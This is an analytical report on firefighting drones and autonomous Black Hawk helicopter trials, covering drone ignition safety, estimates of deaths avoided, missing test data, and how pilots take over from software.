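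The impact tests do apply to authorised drones, because permission to fly does not change a drone's mass or speed. If anything, the results are more worrying for authorised drones, because many hobby drones weigh a pound or two, while an agency drone can weigh up to 55 pounds and still count as small. In the simulations, drones of 25 and 55 pounds made a light helicopter uncontrollable when they hit its main rotor, but the 2.7-pound drone did not. Drones that carry useful amounts of water would be heavier still.

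A collision should be much less likely with an agency drone, because its pilot flies under the supervisor's instructions. This protection lasts only as long as the drone stays where the supervisor expects it to be. When software flies a drone out of its operator's sight, nobody responsible for the drone can see what is coming toward it, as was the case with Akemann. Either the drone has to detect other aircraft by itself, or somebody has to keep them away from it.

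Authorised drones could also halt firefighting flights, even when flown correctly. A helicopter pilot who glimpses a quadcopter is unlikely to know whether it belongs to the Forest Service or to a spectator. The more drones an agency flies, the more often someone will have to check whose drone it was before the aircraft can carry on. A display showing the position of every authorised aircraft, like those NASA has tried over fires, could make that check much quicker.

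## The Forest Service drone programme and the people it keeps out of danger

The U.S. Forest Service manages 193 million acres of national forest and grassland and has the largest record of authorised drone flying at American fires. If drones keep people out of danger, that record should show it. People pilot these drones remotely, so the record can help show what happens when a pilot moves from a cockpit to the ground, but it is little help in judging software that makes the decisions.

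### How much the programme has grown

According to Avitt, the agency's drone flights on active incidents increased by 2,483% between 2019 and 2025, or to nearly 26 flights in 2025 for every one in 2019. The figure comes from a photo caption that does not give the number of flights, and the starting point was very low. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *FS UAS Program Update* (2019), in May 2019 the agency had no official drone fleet and had just trained its first 30 pilots. They flew drones owned by the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management.

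Later counts are much better. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, Forest Service pilots made 17,255 flights lasting 4,536 hours, up from 10,205 flights the year before, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *FY24 FS UAS Report*. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, the agency had 342 drones and 371 pilots. But the flight totals cover all uses, including pilot training and surveys of roads and insect damage. The two heaviest models made about 4,500 flights for their main wildfire uses. If 2025 was similar, an increase of 2,483% implies only about 175 flights in 2019.

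Hours by task give a clearer picture of the fire work:

| Flight hours by fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting prescribed burns | 22 | 33 | 44 | 140 | 550 |
| Infrared imagery of prescribed burns | 2 | 22 | 37 | 129 | 212 |
| Lighting fire at wildfires | 23 | 55 | 95 | 112 | 305 |
| Infrared imagery of wildfires | 188 | 272 | 322 | 578 | 1,092 |
| Total | 235 | 382 | 498 | 959 | 2,159 |

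A prescribed burn is a fire that managers light in chosen weather to clear vegetation that could feed a wildfire. Drones spent 19 times as many hours lighting fires in 2024 as in 2020, and most of that growth was at prescribed burns.

The Office of Aviation Services' *FY 2025 DOI Aviation Safety Summary and Annual Report* (2026) shows that the Interior Department's drone flights, by contrast, fell by about a quarter, from 10,620 in 2019 to a preliminary 7,993 in 2025. They dropped to 2,764 in 2020 before beginning to recover. The Bureau of Land Management blames that drop on the pandemic and a departmental order that halted non-emergency drone flights because of security concerns about foreign-made equipment.

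Interior also had a head start in flying drones at wildfires. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *DOI Supported UAS Use on Wildland Fire (2019 Projected)* shows 10 flights on wildfires in 2015 and 1,465 in 2018, with a forecast of 3,000 for 2019. Part of the Forest Service's growth therefore probably came from taking over work that Interior's drones had done before. The two agencies together made about 23,500 drone flights for all purposes in 2024, a little more than twice Interior's total for 2019, so "doubled" describes the growth in drone flying in general better than "up 2,483%" does.

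### How wildland firefighters die

About 310 people died in American wildland firefighting between 1990 and 2006, or 18 a year. Aircraft crashes, vehicle crashes, heart attacks and burnovers (when a fire overruns people) each caused between a fifth and a quarter of the deaths. Drones can do little to prevent vehicle crashes, and drone crews also have to drive to the fire. Drones might prevent some heart attacks by sparing people a steep climb with heavy gear, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

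More recent figures often combine wildland firefighters with the rest of the fire service. ASIS International's *Mapping the Blaze* cites a National Fire Protection Association count of 70 line-of-duty deaths among American firefighters in 2021. Two of the 70, or 3%, died in an aircraft crash at a wildfire. The total includes people who died in ordinary city and volunteer service, so the share among wildland firefighters alone must have been higher.

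Wildland firefighter deaths have trended downward overall, but entrapments, in which a fire cuts off a crew's escape, have not fallen much, according to *The Real Risk Wildland Firefighters Face*, an opinion article in Commercial UAV News. The article attributes improved survival of entrapments to better fire shelters, training and rescue. Replacing a helicopter with a drone does not help a trapped crew. If the article is right, though, shelters have not stopped crews from getting trapped, and an infrared drone could help prevent this by showing them where the fire is heading.

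Flying has also become safer. At the U.S. Department of the Interior, the accident rate fell from 10.41 per 100,000 flight hours in roughly the decade ending in 1985 to 3.58 in the decade ending in 2025, and the department's one crewed accident in fiscal 2025 killed nobody. The U.S. Forest Service had five aircraft accidents and four deaths in 62,472 flight hours in fiscal 2004, or 8.0 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with its 15-year average of 6.29. These rates cover all kinds of flying, from wildlife surveys to water drops, and many accidents are not fatal. Still, replacing an average hour of crewed flying with a drone probably prevents fewer deaths now than it would have in 1980.

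The U.S. Forest Service's *Forest Service UAS Policy* identifies aerial ignition as the job where drones can most reduce people's exposure to danger, because helicopters have to fly low and slowly to do it.

### How a drone lights a fire

The drone and the helicopter use the same chemistry. Miller (2026), in *Igniting the future*, describes it at the Blackberry prescribed burn in Montana, where the crew used an Alta X, a quadcopter that can lift 35 pounds. The sequence is as follows:

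1. A crew member fills a dispenser under the drone with plastic capsules about the size of ping-pong balls. Each contains potassium permanganate, a powder that reacts strongly with many liquids.
2. The firing boss, who is in charge of lighting the burn, tells the pilot where to put fire, and the pilot flies the drone there.
3. The dispenser injects a capsule with ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze.
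4. The dispenser drops the capsule straight away. The two chemicals heat up as they react, and the capsule bursts into flame on the ground, usually within about half a minute.
5. The drone comes back for a fresh battery and more capsules. At Blackberry it did this every 15 minutes.

The delay between injection and flame gives the capsule time to fall clear of the aircraft. If the dispenser jams with an injected capsule inside, the fire starts on board. That is an emergency for everyone in a helicopter's cabin, whereas on a drone it may destroy only the drone. A burning drone that comes down somewhere dry could still start another fire.

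Some dispensers have a geofence, a boundary that the operator draws on a digital map. The software blocks any release outside it, even if the pilot flies across the line, which helps prevent the drone from dropping fire on the wrong side of the fireline. The geofence can't stop wind from carrying embers over the line, and it can fail if the map or the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong.

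Forest Service drones dropped 733,115 capsules in fiscal 2024 and treated 188,986 acres in 855 flight hours. They averaged about four capsules an acre and 14 a minute. The spacing matters because fires that start close together can merge and burn much hotter than the firing boss wants.

The equipment was limited at first. NWCG's *UAS Aerial Ignition Update* (2019) covers the first full season of trials, in which interagency crews made 264 flights at 13 wildfires and prescribed burns in eight states. One system could treat about 500 acres a day. High winds and tall trees caused problems, and a small motor in the dispenser sometimes failed under heavy use. But a thermal camera on the drone let crews scout and burn in smoke and at night.

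In 2020, drone crews worked at night on the Pine Gulch Fire, in steep and often inaccessible country in Colorado. Mark Bathrick, who directed the Interior Department's Office of Aviation Services, described how they lit the ridge tops so that fire would back slowly downhill and burn the vegetation before the main fire arrived. They made 161 flights over 18 days and dropped 60,000 capsules. Walking those ridges in the dark with torches would have been very dangerous.

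A helicopter doing the same job typically carries a pilot, someone to direct the lighting and someone to run the dispenser. If its engine fails, the pilot needs height or forward speed to keep the rotor turning and land safely, but ignition flights are low and slow, over ground that may be on fire.

In March 2015, a helicopter crashed during aerial ignition of a prescribed burn in Mississippi's De Soto National Forest, killing two of the three people on board. In March 2019, another crashed while working on a prescribed burn in the Sam Houston National Forest in Texas, killing one of the three on board. If drones had lit those two burns, nobody would have been in the air. Some of the people who died might still have been on the ground nearby, but they would have been much safer there if an aircraft lost power.

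### How many deaths this prevents

The best starting point for an estimate is the Forest Service's Southern Region, which uses far more prescribed fire than the others. In fiscal 2024 it counted 118 burns on which drones replaced a helicopter. The rest of the calculation needs assumptions:

- Each burn would have needed three hours of helicopter flying with three people on board. That makes 354 flight hours and 1,062 person-hours.
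- A fatal crash kills 1.5 people on average, as in Mississippi and Texas.
- Each drone crew has three people who spend six hours at the burn, or 2,124 person-hours in all.
- The drone crew's work is as dangerous as logging, one of the deadliest jobs in the country, which kills about 100 of every 100,000 full-time workers a year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is one death per two million person-hours.

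The helicopter's crash rate is the hardest number to choose. The US Helicopter Safety Team's *USHST Monthly Safety Report for October 2025* (2025) gives 1.45 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for agricultural flying from 2021 to 2025. Crop spraying is also done at low altitude, so this rate is a reasonable stand-in, but it is probably an underestimate. At that rate, the two fatal ignition crashes in the ten years to 2019 would imply about 138,000 hours of ignition flying, or nearly 14,000 a year, which is more than a fifth of the hours that all Forest Service aircraft flew in 2004. Helicopters almost certainly spent much less time than that lighting fires, so the true rate is likely to be several times higher. Two crashes are too few to show how many times higher, so the table also includes a second case at ten times the agricultural rate.

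| Expected per year | Agricultural rate | Ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal helicopter crashes avoided | 0.0051 | 0.051 |
| Helicopter deaths avoided | 0.0077 | 0.077 |
| Deaths among drone crews | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Net deaths avoided | 0.0066 | 0.076 |
| Years of such burning per death avoided | about 150 | about 13 |

On these assumptions, the saving is real but small. Even in the second column, one region would have to continue this for 13 years to prevent one death. The benefit would be larger if it included burns in other regions and the serious injuries prevented.

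Exposure, counted in person-hours, doubles in this example. Drone crews spend 2,124 hours near the burn to spare helicopter crews 1,062 hours in the air. Using drones is still worthwhile because an hour in the helicopter is about 15 times as dangerous as an hour on the ground, even at the lower crash rate. The drone crew's job would have to be about seven times as deadly as logging to cancel the reduction in risk.

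The example is also somewhat biased against drones. It leaves out the people on the ground who fuel a helicopter and load its capsules, as well as the people who light fires with torches. At Blackberry, a crew of 30 worked across 700 acres, lighting strips along the edge of the burn while the drone lit the interior. Without a drone or a helicopter, some of them would have had to carry fire through the interior on foot, past loose rocks and weak trees. How much walking drones save depends on the terrain, and nobody seems to have counted it nationally.

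However, the example leaves out anything the drone might hit. That simplification is fair at a prescribed burn with no other aircraft, but much less fair at a wildfire.

### Do drones replace flights or add to them?

The figure of 118 burns could be doubted even if all the arithmetic is correct, because it is the Forest Service's own count and depends on what managers would have done without a drone. They might have hired a helicopter, lit the burn by hand or left the land unburnt. If they would have left it unburnt, the drone kept nobody out of a helicopter and helped put a whole crew on the ground.

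At the agricultural crash rate, the saving disappears if, without drones, helicopters would have flown on fewer than about 16 of the 118 burns and the rest would not have happened. The Forest Service's count seems unlikely to be that wrong. But the objection is stronger outside the Southern Region. Miller describes drone ignition in the Northern Rockies as having "added" 6,401 acres of prescribed fire in 2025. Extra burning may well improve safety in the long run by leaving less vegetation to fuel a wildfire, but that is a different benefit from taking people out of helicopters.

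National totals partly support the sceptic. Interior's drone flights rose from 3,050 in 2021 to 7,993 in 2025. If drones had been replacing crewed flying on a large scale, crewed hours should have fallen, but they were 54,011 in 2025, slightly above the five-year average of about 53,200. Helicopter hours fell by more than a fifth between 2024 and 2025, but contracted planes flew 35% more. One year's change could easily come from a different fire season or new contracts. Since most of Interior's drone flights are short and many are for training, even complete replacement might be too small to see in the total.

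Fire managers at the Forest Service and CAL FIRE describe some drone flights that replace crewed ones and some that are additional. In *Beyond the Horizon*, Sweet interviewed Dirk Giles, who runs the Forest Service's drone programme, and Peter York, CAL FIRE's chief of drone operations. York said that drones reduce the need for crewed reconnaissance flights, and would "imagine" that helicopter costs are falling as a result. That is an informed guess rather than a record of cancelled flights. York also said that drones can sometimes fly when helicopters are down, particularly at night. Those flights don't replace crewed ones, so they take no pilot out of danger.

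This applies to much of the infrared work, which is the largest fire use in the Forest Service's figures. Its value depends on how much time it saves people on the ground. Suppose an hour of infrared flying takes three people three hours near the fire, counting travel and preparation, or nine person-hours. If the images save a crew of twenty half an hour of walking around looking for hot spots, that is ten person-hours, so the flight reduces total exposure. This seems easy to achieve on a large fire with a long edge to check. A flight that only produces video for a briefing might save no walking, unless it changes where somebody sends a crew.

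Drones have not led to a national increase in prescribed burning either. The Forest Service's drones lit 134,381 acres nationwide in what appears to be 2025, according to Miller, down from 188,986 in fiscal 2024. Prescribed burning as a whole fell further, from over 1.6 million acres in 2024 to about 900,000 in 2025, according to an NPR analysis that LAist published. Forest Service employees said staff cuts had slowed the agency's work. Drones may make a burn safer or quicker to light, but people still have to plan it and keep it contained.

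The evidence that drones keep people out of danger is strongest for aerial ignition in the South, where the Forest Service recorded direct replacement. For infrared work, the benefit is plausible but mostly unmeasured. Only about 19% of the agency's roughly 4,500 drone hours in fiscal 2024 went on lighting fires of any kind, and 23% went on training. Total flight counts, and percentages based on them, are therefore a poor measure of how much danger the programme has removed.

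### The rules for an authorised drone crew

The National Interagency Fire Center's *Wildland Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Information and Mission Procedures* requires anyone who wants to fly a drone at a federally managed fire to first take a course in incident operations and complete a task book, a list of skills that an evaluator checks off on the job. Forest Service pilots take a basic flying course before that. The incident course covers radio communication, keeping clear of other aircraft in the Fire Traffic Area and flying beyond visual line of sight. Pilots who want to drop capsules usually go on to an ignition academy.

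Of the 60 Forest Service pilots who took the course in fiscal 2024, 17 had fully qualified by the end of the year and 35 were still trainees. Pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days to stay current. At the end of that year, 73% of the agency's trained drone pilots were up to date with their training and practice flights. This isn't terrible for a programme that had added a third of its pilots in a year, but the total of 371 overstates how many pilots were ready to go to a fire.

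At the fire, the crew leader checks that the drone and its payload suit the job and that the pilot is qualified on that model. NWCG also requires the leader to arrange travel to and from the fireline with the supervisor of that part of the fire, and to find places to take off and land. Drone crews often work close to the fire, so a landing spot on a road outside the burn is much better for them than one on a ridge with a single way out, even if the view is worse.

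The national standards include scripts for the pilot's request to launch, so that a supervisor who is already managing a dozen aircraft hears the same information in the same order each time. Giles said supervisors have become used to these requests, and drone pilots and supervisors now take part in each other's training. This probably does as much for safety as any piece of equipment, because a supervisor who has never worked with a drone has good reason to keep it on the ground.

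A drone's clearance includes an altitude, but where there isn't enough room to separate aircraft vertically, the supervisor has to keep the drone and helicopters in different places or fly them at different times, as with crewed aircraft. Giles also said that the agency's drones can identify nearby aircraft. This helps the drone's pilot avoid them, but it doesn't make the drone appear on a helicopter pilot's display.

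Drones have the lowest priority when the airspace is full. York said that CAL FIRE's drone crews may not get access to an area while aircraft are dropping water or retardant there. A drone already in the air may have to land at once to give way to a crewed aircraft, and its pilot must bring it back if the supervisor asks for the airspace. The crew loses very little flying time by landing early, because an Alta X flight lasts 16 minutes on average and the drone would soon have needed a new battery anyway.

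### How much the software may decide

These rules allow supervised autonomy. Forest Service pilots train on automated mapping flights, and software can also space the capsules and enforce the geofence during ignition. CAL FIRE is more conservative, and York described its flying as mainly manual.

The rules do not provide for a fully autonomous mission. The Forest Service defines the ignition operator's job as flying the drone and dropping fire under the supervision of the firing boss or someone the firing boss has chosen. A person therefore decides where each strip of fire goes, and another person can tell the pilot to stop. Human control matters more for ignition than for mapping because an ignition drone that follows the wrong route can light a fire behind a crew.

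Assigning a pilot to each drone also limits how far the safety benefit can grow. The Forest Service would need about twice as many pilots and observers near the fireline to fly twice as many drones at once over a fire. It had 172 fully qualified fire drone pilots nationwide at the end of fiscal 2024.

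## The autonomous Black Hawk helicopter tests in California

Small drones can map or light fires, but they cannot carry enough water to put out much of a fire. In April 2025, two companies tested a full-size helicopter instead. Sikorsky, Lockheed Martin's helicopter company, supplied an optionally piloted Black Hawk, and Rain, a startup in Alameda, California, supplied firefighting software. The helicopter flew near Hesperia, beside the San Bernardino National Forest, and dropped water on fires that local firefighters had lit for the test.

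A person on the ground assigned the helicopter's tasks from a tablet while safety pilots sat in the cockpit with their hands off the controls. This was supervised autonomy, although both companies call the helicopter autonomous. With pilots on board, it wasn't strictly a drone, but the tests are relevant to drones because Sikorsky built the same aircraft to fly with nobody in it.

### Two layers of software

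The lower layer is Sikorsky's MATRIX, which flies the helicopter. In an older Black Hawk, rods and pulleys connect the pilot's controls to the rotors. Sikorsky and Collins Aerospace replaced them with a fly-by-wire system, which uses electric actuators and a flight control computer. According to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Joins Sikorsky in Revolutionizing Approach* (2019), the system is triple redundant, so a single failure should not leave the helicopter uncontrollable. The pilot's stick now sends electrical signals to a computer, and software can do the same. MATRIX also uses cameras and other sensors to generate its own flight plan, and The Jerusalem Post reports that it has a development kit for adding other companies' software.

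Rain's system, the upper layer, finds and tracks the fire, plans the attack, and determines where the helicopter should go and when to release the water.

If the flying software, MATRIX, fails, the helicopter may crash, whereas a failure in Rain's system may leave it flying normally but dropping its water on bare ground or on a fire crew. MATRIX first flew in a Black Hawk in 2019, and Rain and Sikorsky began their joint flights in 2023. A long safety record for MATRIX would therefore be little evidence of how well Rain's system recognises fires and people.

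### One mission, from tablet to water

Lockheed Martin's *Rain and Sikorsky Test Advanced Aerial Firefighting Technologies Using Autonomous Black Hawk* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the tests. To begin a mission, the ground operator used Rain's tablet to send the helicopter to a 189,000-gallon water tank less than a mile from three neighbouring hilltop burn sites. The helicopter hovered over the tank and filled a 324-gallon bucket hanging on a 40-foot line.

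The operator then told the helicopter to look for a fire. It searched with a thermal sensor, determined the fire's position and streamed video to the tablet. Rain's software estimated the fire's size and calculated a path, speed and height for the approach. It allowed for the wind, chose when to release the water, and aimed for a set amount of water per unit area.

Timing the release is harder than it sounds because the water keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, the distance it travels is:

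*d = v × √(2h/g)*

Here *v* is the helicopter's forward speed, *h* is the height of the bucket above the ground and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the bucket is 80 feet up and moving at 40 knots, the water takes about 2.2 seconds to fall and lands 150 feet ahead of the release point. If the software opens the bucket half a second late, the water overshoots by 34 feet. If the water drifted at the speed of the wind for the whole fall, misjudging a crosswind by 10 knots would put it nearly 40 feet off to the side.

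The wind at Hesperia sometimes gusted to 30 knots (35 miles per hour), which made the tests much harder than a calm-weather demonstration, especially with a full bucket. The 324 gallons of water in the bucket weighed about 2,700 pounds, and a load on a 40-foot line swings back and forth roughly every seven seconds. The site was also 3,300 feet above sea level, where thinner air gives a rotor less lift.

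In other respects the task was easy. Firefighters built the brush piles, so everyone knew roughly where the fires would be and that nobody was underneath. The tank was only a minute or so away and held enough water for more than 580 buckets. At a real fire, the software might have to search a whole hillside, tell a fire from sun-heated rock and find a crew hidden under trees.

### Missing results

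The helicopter flew a total of 24 hours over two weeks in California. Lockheed Martin does not report how close the drops landed to their targets, how many runs failed or how often the safety pilots took over. San Bernardino County Fire, which hosted the demonstration, mentions "targeted drops with precision" but gives no measurements either. Neither company seems to have published measurements since.

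The closest thing to an accuracy result comes from an earlier demonstration in Connecticut in October 2024. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and Rain Successfully Demonstrate Autonomous Flight with Wildfire Mission Autonomy* (2024) reports that guests used a tablet to send the Black Hawk against a propane-fuelled ring of fire 12 inches across, with flames three to six inches high. The helicopter made three drops in a crosswind of 8 to 10 knots and put the fire out each time.

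Three successes in three attempts is a good demonstration but weak evidence of reliability. A system that hit only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in 20 sets of three drops. The size of the ring also makes the result sound more precise than it was, because a bucketful of water spreads much wider than one foot and could land well off centre and still put out the flames. The distance from the ring to the middle of each drop would be a much more useful measure.

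The helicopter's 24 flight hours are too few to establish that it is safe. If it had no accidents in that time, the usual 95% upper limit on its accident rate is three divided by 24, or one accident every eight hours. Nobody expects a rate that high, but the data can't rule it out. The Interior Department's crewed aircraft had 3.58 accidents per 100,000 hours in the decade to 2025. The autonomous helicopter would need about 84,000 accident-free hours to show with the same confidence that it was no worse. Sikorsky will presumably have to rely on simulation and on the record of MATRIX in other aircraft.

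In January 2025, California legislator Cottie Petrie-Norris introduced AB 270, a bill that might have produced better data. It would have set up a state trial, which she expected to take three years and cost $15 million, according to Politico's *Eat Dust, Drones* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 270* (2025) lists measurements suggested in the amended bill, including performance in different winds, ability to detect people and equipment in the drop zone, and time spent under automatic and manual control. The operator would also have had to give the legislature its accident reports. The bill stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in May 2025 and died the following January.

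An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on *AB 270* (2025) questioned whether the state needed to pay for a trial when demonstrations were already under way. This objection is weak, because the demonstrations have not produced the measurements that the bill asked for. The campaign group Oakland Privacy raised a better objection, quoting a Government Accountability Office finding that agencies' studies lacked information on how well their existing firefighting aircraft performed. Without similar figures for crewed helicopters, even a precise accuracy score for the Black Hawk would be hard to interpret.

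The California tests offer little support for Petrie-Norris's hope that autonomous helicopters could work in winds too strong for human pilots. Gusts during the January 2025 Los Angeles fires reached 72 miles per hour around Malibu and Pacific Palisades and 79 around Pasadena and Altadena, more than twice the strongest at Hesperia. Removing the pilot doesn't strengthen the airframe or stop the wind from scattering the water. When a legislator asked whether the helicopters would help significantly in high winds, Brian Fennessy, then Orange County's fire chief, said he didn't know about "significantly" but was sure they would make a difference. He said it was "still to be determined" whether they would do better in such winds than ordinary Black Hawks or Firehawks.

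### Flying alongside a crewed helicopter

During one series of drops, a crewed Sikorsky S-76 that the Orange County Fire Authority uses for airborne command flew near the Black Hawk. Lockheed Martin says the flight demonstrated that the autonomous aircraft and a human-piloted helicopter could communicate in the same Fire Traffic Area.

This is useful because aircraft over a fire stay apart mainly by talking to a supervisor, but Lockheed Martin does not say who spoke to the S-76 crew. If it was the safety pilots, the crew was simply talking to other pilots, as usual. If it was the ground operator, the flight comes closer to showing how a pilotless helicopter would work. Anyone on the radio can call off a drop, so the operator of a pilotless helicopter would have to hear a firefighter's warning and stop the run from the tablet, perhaps with only a few seconds left.

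The joint flight did not test collision avoidance. Each crew knew the other helicopter was there, and the Black Hawk's safety pilots could look out of the window. The two aircraft could have stayed apart because everyone followed the plan, even if the software had no information about the S-76.

Engineers would test collision avoidance by flying a second aircraft toward the Black Hawk without giving the software its position in advance. They would normally start in simulation, then keep the aircraft at safely different heights during the first real flights. They would measure how far away the software detected the other aircraft, which way the Black Hawk turned, how close the two came, and how often the Black Hawk dodged something that wasn't there. Two helicopters flying head-on at 100 knots each close a gap of one nautical mile in 18 seconds, so late detection leaves little time for a gentle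 turn.

Another company has since tested obstacle avoidance with a Black Hawk. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) describes flights in Tennessee involving the developer Near Earth Autonomy, in which the helicopter landed automatically, followed terrain and received mission changes remotely. Avoiding trees and towers is useful over a fire, but other aircraft are harder to avoid because they move and may turn toward the helicopter just as the software tries to avoid them.

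### Taking over from the software

Control of the Black Hawk can pass between the pilot and the autonomous system in two ways, one of which takes place on the ground. In Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022), a pilot at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, turns a cockpit switch from two to zero, gets out and walks away. The helicopter then runs through its checks, starts its engines and takes off. Nobody has to rush, because the aircraft is standing still when the pilot gives up control.

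Control can also pass between the autonomous system and a pilot in flight. MATRIX offers piloted and fully autonomous modes, with others in between. Vertical, a helicopter magazine, reported that in an early Black Hawk trial a pilot could "set it and forget it" on long surveillance flights. In California, the team also demonstrated the change from autonomous to piloted flight. Lockheed Martin does not say whether any of these changes were unplanned, which matters because an emergency change is much harder than a planned one with everybody ready.

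A pilot who distrusts the planned route or drop can fly the helicopter by hand. But the helicopter is fly-by-wire, with no rods and pulleys as a backup, so the pilot's commands still pass through the flight control computers. Taking over can correct for a bad plan or a sensor error, but it can't help if all of those computers fail. Their triple redundancy therefore matters even with two pilots on board.

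A pilot taking over in an emergency first has to notice the problem and understand what the software is doing. The pilot also needs a clear signal of who has control, because otherwise neither the pilot nor the software may be flying. Then the helicopter needs enough height and distance to respond. At 60 knots it covers about 100 feet a second, so if the software fails to detect a power line 800 feet ahead, the pilot has eight seconds. Someone watching closely might take four seconds to notice, decide and grip the controls, and a loaded helicopter might need three more to climb clear. That leaves one second to spare, so a pilot who was looking at a map would probably be too late.

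Rain told the legislature's staff that it was working with infrastructure experts on better maps of power lines, which satellite images often miss.

A military crash shows how a takeover can come too late. On 5 June 2013, an uncrewed K-MAX cargo helicopter was carrying 2,000 pounds of food in a net to a Marine outpost in Afghanistan. According to UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, a reprint of a Washington Post article about the investigation, the remote operators expected a 15-mile-per-hour headwind, but the helicopter met a tailwind and its load began to swing. They tried to turn the helicopter into the wind, but the swinging grew worse and it crashed on the landing zone, hurting nobody.

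The investigators concluded that the helicopter could not recover by itself and that its operators had stepped in too slowly. People near the landing zone should have sent an updated wind report and warned the operators that the helicopter was out of control. The investigators recommended better communication with observers on the ground and training on swinging loads.

This crash is relevant to the California tests because the Black Hawk's full bucket weighed more than the K-MAX's cargo and the gusts were stronger. Software has improved in the twelve years since and may well have solved the problem, and a safety pilot would feel the load swinging long before a remote operator saw it. But with nobody on board, a remote operator would again depend on video, instruments and somebody watching from the ground.

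Better automation also makes this kind of supervision harder. A safety pilot who has to step in every ten minutes stays alert, but after 50 uneventful flights it is hard to keep expecting the next one to go wrong.

### Earlier firefighting trials

Lockheed Martin and Kaman first demonstrated an optionally piloted helicopter for firefighting, Kaman's K-MAX, to federal fire officials in New York state in November 2014. In October 2015 they took it to a helicopter base near Boise, Idaho. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior, U.S. Forest Service Explore Use of Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), it delivered cargo, hit single targets with water and used a bucket to build a line of drops.

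The helicopter completed seven tasks in about an hour and a half, the Associated Press reported in *Feds eye pilotless helicopters to battle wildfires* (2015). A safety pilot often held both hands in the air to show about 200 observers that nobody was touching the controls. Officials said that if the helicopter lost contact with its operators, it could finish its task or fly to a chosen landing site after a set time, such as ten minutes. In November 2015, Lockheed Martin used a small drone to locate a fire for the K-MAX, while a prototype traffic system tracked both aircraft and sent information to air traffic control (Lockheed Martin, 2015).

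Mark Bathrick of the Interior Department thought pilotless aircraft could fly above fire lines the next summer. Vertical reported that the department planned to try the K-MAX on a controlled burn and then on a real forest fire. No pilotless K-MAX seems to have entered regular fire service. Nearly ten years later, Sikorsky and Rain were still dropping water on staged fires with safety pilots on board.

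| Date | Helicopter and place | Main task | On board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | K-MAX, Idaho | Water and cargo drops | Safety pilot |
| February 2022 | Black Hawk, Kentucky | 30-minute flight | Nobody |
| October 2022 | Black Hawk, Arizona | Carrying blood and an external load | Nobody |
| October 2024 | Black Hawk, Connecticut | Drops on a propane fire | Safety pilots |
| April 2025 | Black Hawk, California | Drops on propane and brush fires | Safety pilots |

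The Arizona flights, which Sikorsky made with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, come closest to combining the two kinds of test. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* reports three flights totaling 2.4 hours, at speeds of 100 knots. Sikorsky's Black Hawk has flown and carried a load with nobody on board, and it has put out small fires, but it does not appear to have fought a fire with nobody on board.

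### CAL FIRE's agreement with Sikorsky

In September 2025, CAL FIRE and Sikorsky announced a five-year collaboration. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and CAL FIRE Join Forces to Enhance Autonomous Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025) says the collaboration will position them to "explore the development" of an autonomous Firehawk, the firefighting version of the Black Hawk. CAL FIRE had 16 Firehawks at the time. Ryan's *Firehawk Autonomy Development Moves Ahead* describes the agreement as one to develop and test the technology, which is firmer than the companies' wording. The announcement does not include an order, a delivery date or a commitment to fly without pilots.

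Pilots from CAL FIRE and the Los Angeles County and Orange County fire agencies had already tried the optionally piloted Black Hawk in Connecticut and suggested changes. Their involvement is probably the most useful part of the collaboration so far, because they know which parts of a drop take the most attention. Neither CAL FIRE nor Sikorsky seems to have announced an autonomous flight in a Firehawk since the agreement.

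Much work remains before an autonomous Firehawk would be ready for a fire. A Firehawk normally carries 1,000 gallons in a tank under its belly, about three times as much as the Hesperia bucket, and refills through a snorkel. A fixed tank doesn't swing like a bucket, but it changes how the water falls and how the helicopter must hover to refill. In April 2025, Rain told legislative staff that its system for a larger tank existed only in simulation. Lockheed Martin's description of the CAL FIRE agreement mentions no role for Rain, so it's unclear whose software would find the fire and time the drop.

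*Autonomy 'Ready To Take On Wildfire Suppression Mission'* (Warwick, 2025) reported Rain's more confident view that its own system was ready for deployment. That might be fair for a supervised trial with a bucket and an experienced pilot on board, but the published evidence does not support sending the system to a fire alone. The power company PG&E, which partly funded the California tests, has a more cautious plan. PG&E (2025) reported that a senior executive hoped to fit the technology to the Sikorsky helicopters the company already lends to CAL FIRE and county agencies.

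Military testing may move faster. In March 2026, DARPA (2026) announced the delivery of an experimental Black Hawk with MATRIX to the U.S. Army. The Army's flights could add many hours to MATRIX's record, including some with an empty cockpit, but they won't show whether Rain's software can recognise a fire crew through smoke.

### A pilot on board or an empty cockpit

With a pilot on board, the main benefit of autonomy is a lower workload. A pilot on a water drop has to fly low, watch for wires, judge the wind, listen to several radio conversations and release the load at the right moment. If software holds the height and times the drop, the pilot can spend more time looking outside. This could prevent accidents without new clearance procedures, because the pilot can still talk to the supervisor.

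Automating the helicopter reduces pilots' exposure only if the crew gets smaller. A hundred hours of flying with two pilots is 200 person-hours of exposure. If automation cut the accident rate by 30%, the expected harm to the pilots would be the same as from 140 person-hours at the old rate. Flying with one pilot would cut exposure to 100 person-hours, but that pilot would have no colleague to notice a mistake.

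Extra flying could cancel the safety gain. Lockheed Martin promotes autonomy as a way to work in "dangerous and deteriorating conditions, day or night". Suppose an agency that flies 100 hours used it to add another 100 hours at night, with two pilots aboard throughout. The pilots' exposure would double, so the accident rate per hour would have to halve to keep the expected harm to them the same. The additional drops might still save people on the ground.

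A crash cannot kill the crew if nobody is on board. This larger benefit matters most at night or in smoke, when agencies are least willing to send people. In 2015, officials hoped that pilotless helicopters would at least triple the hours when aircraft could fight fires. The gain would be smaller now where crews already fly at night, as the Firehawk's night-vision equipment allows. Agencies could still station pilotless helicopters in remote places without flight crews, and one person might eventually supervise several.

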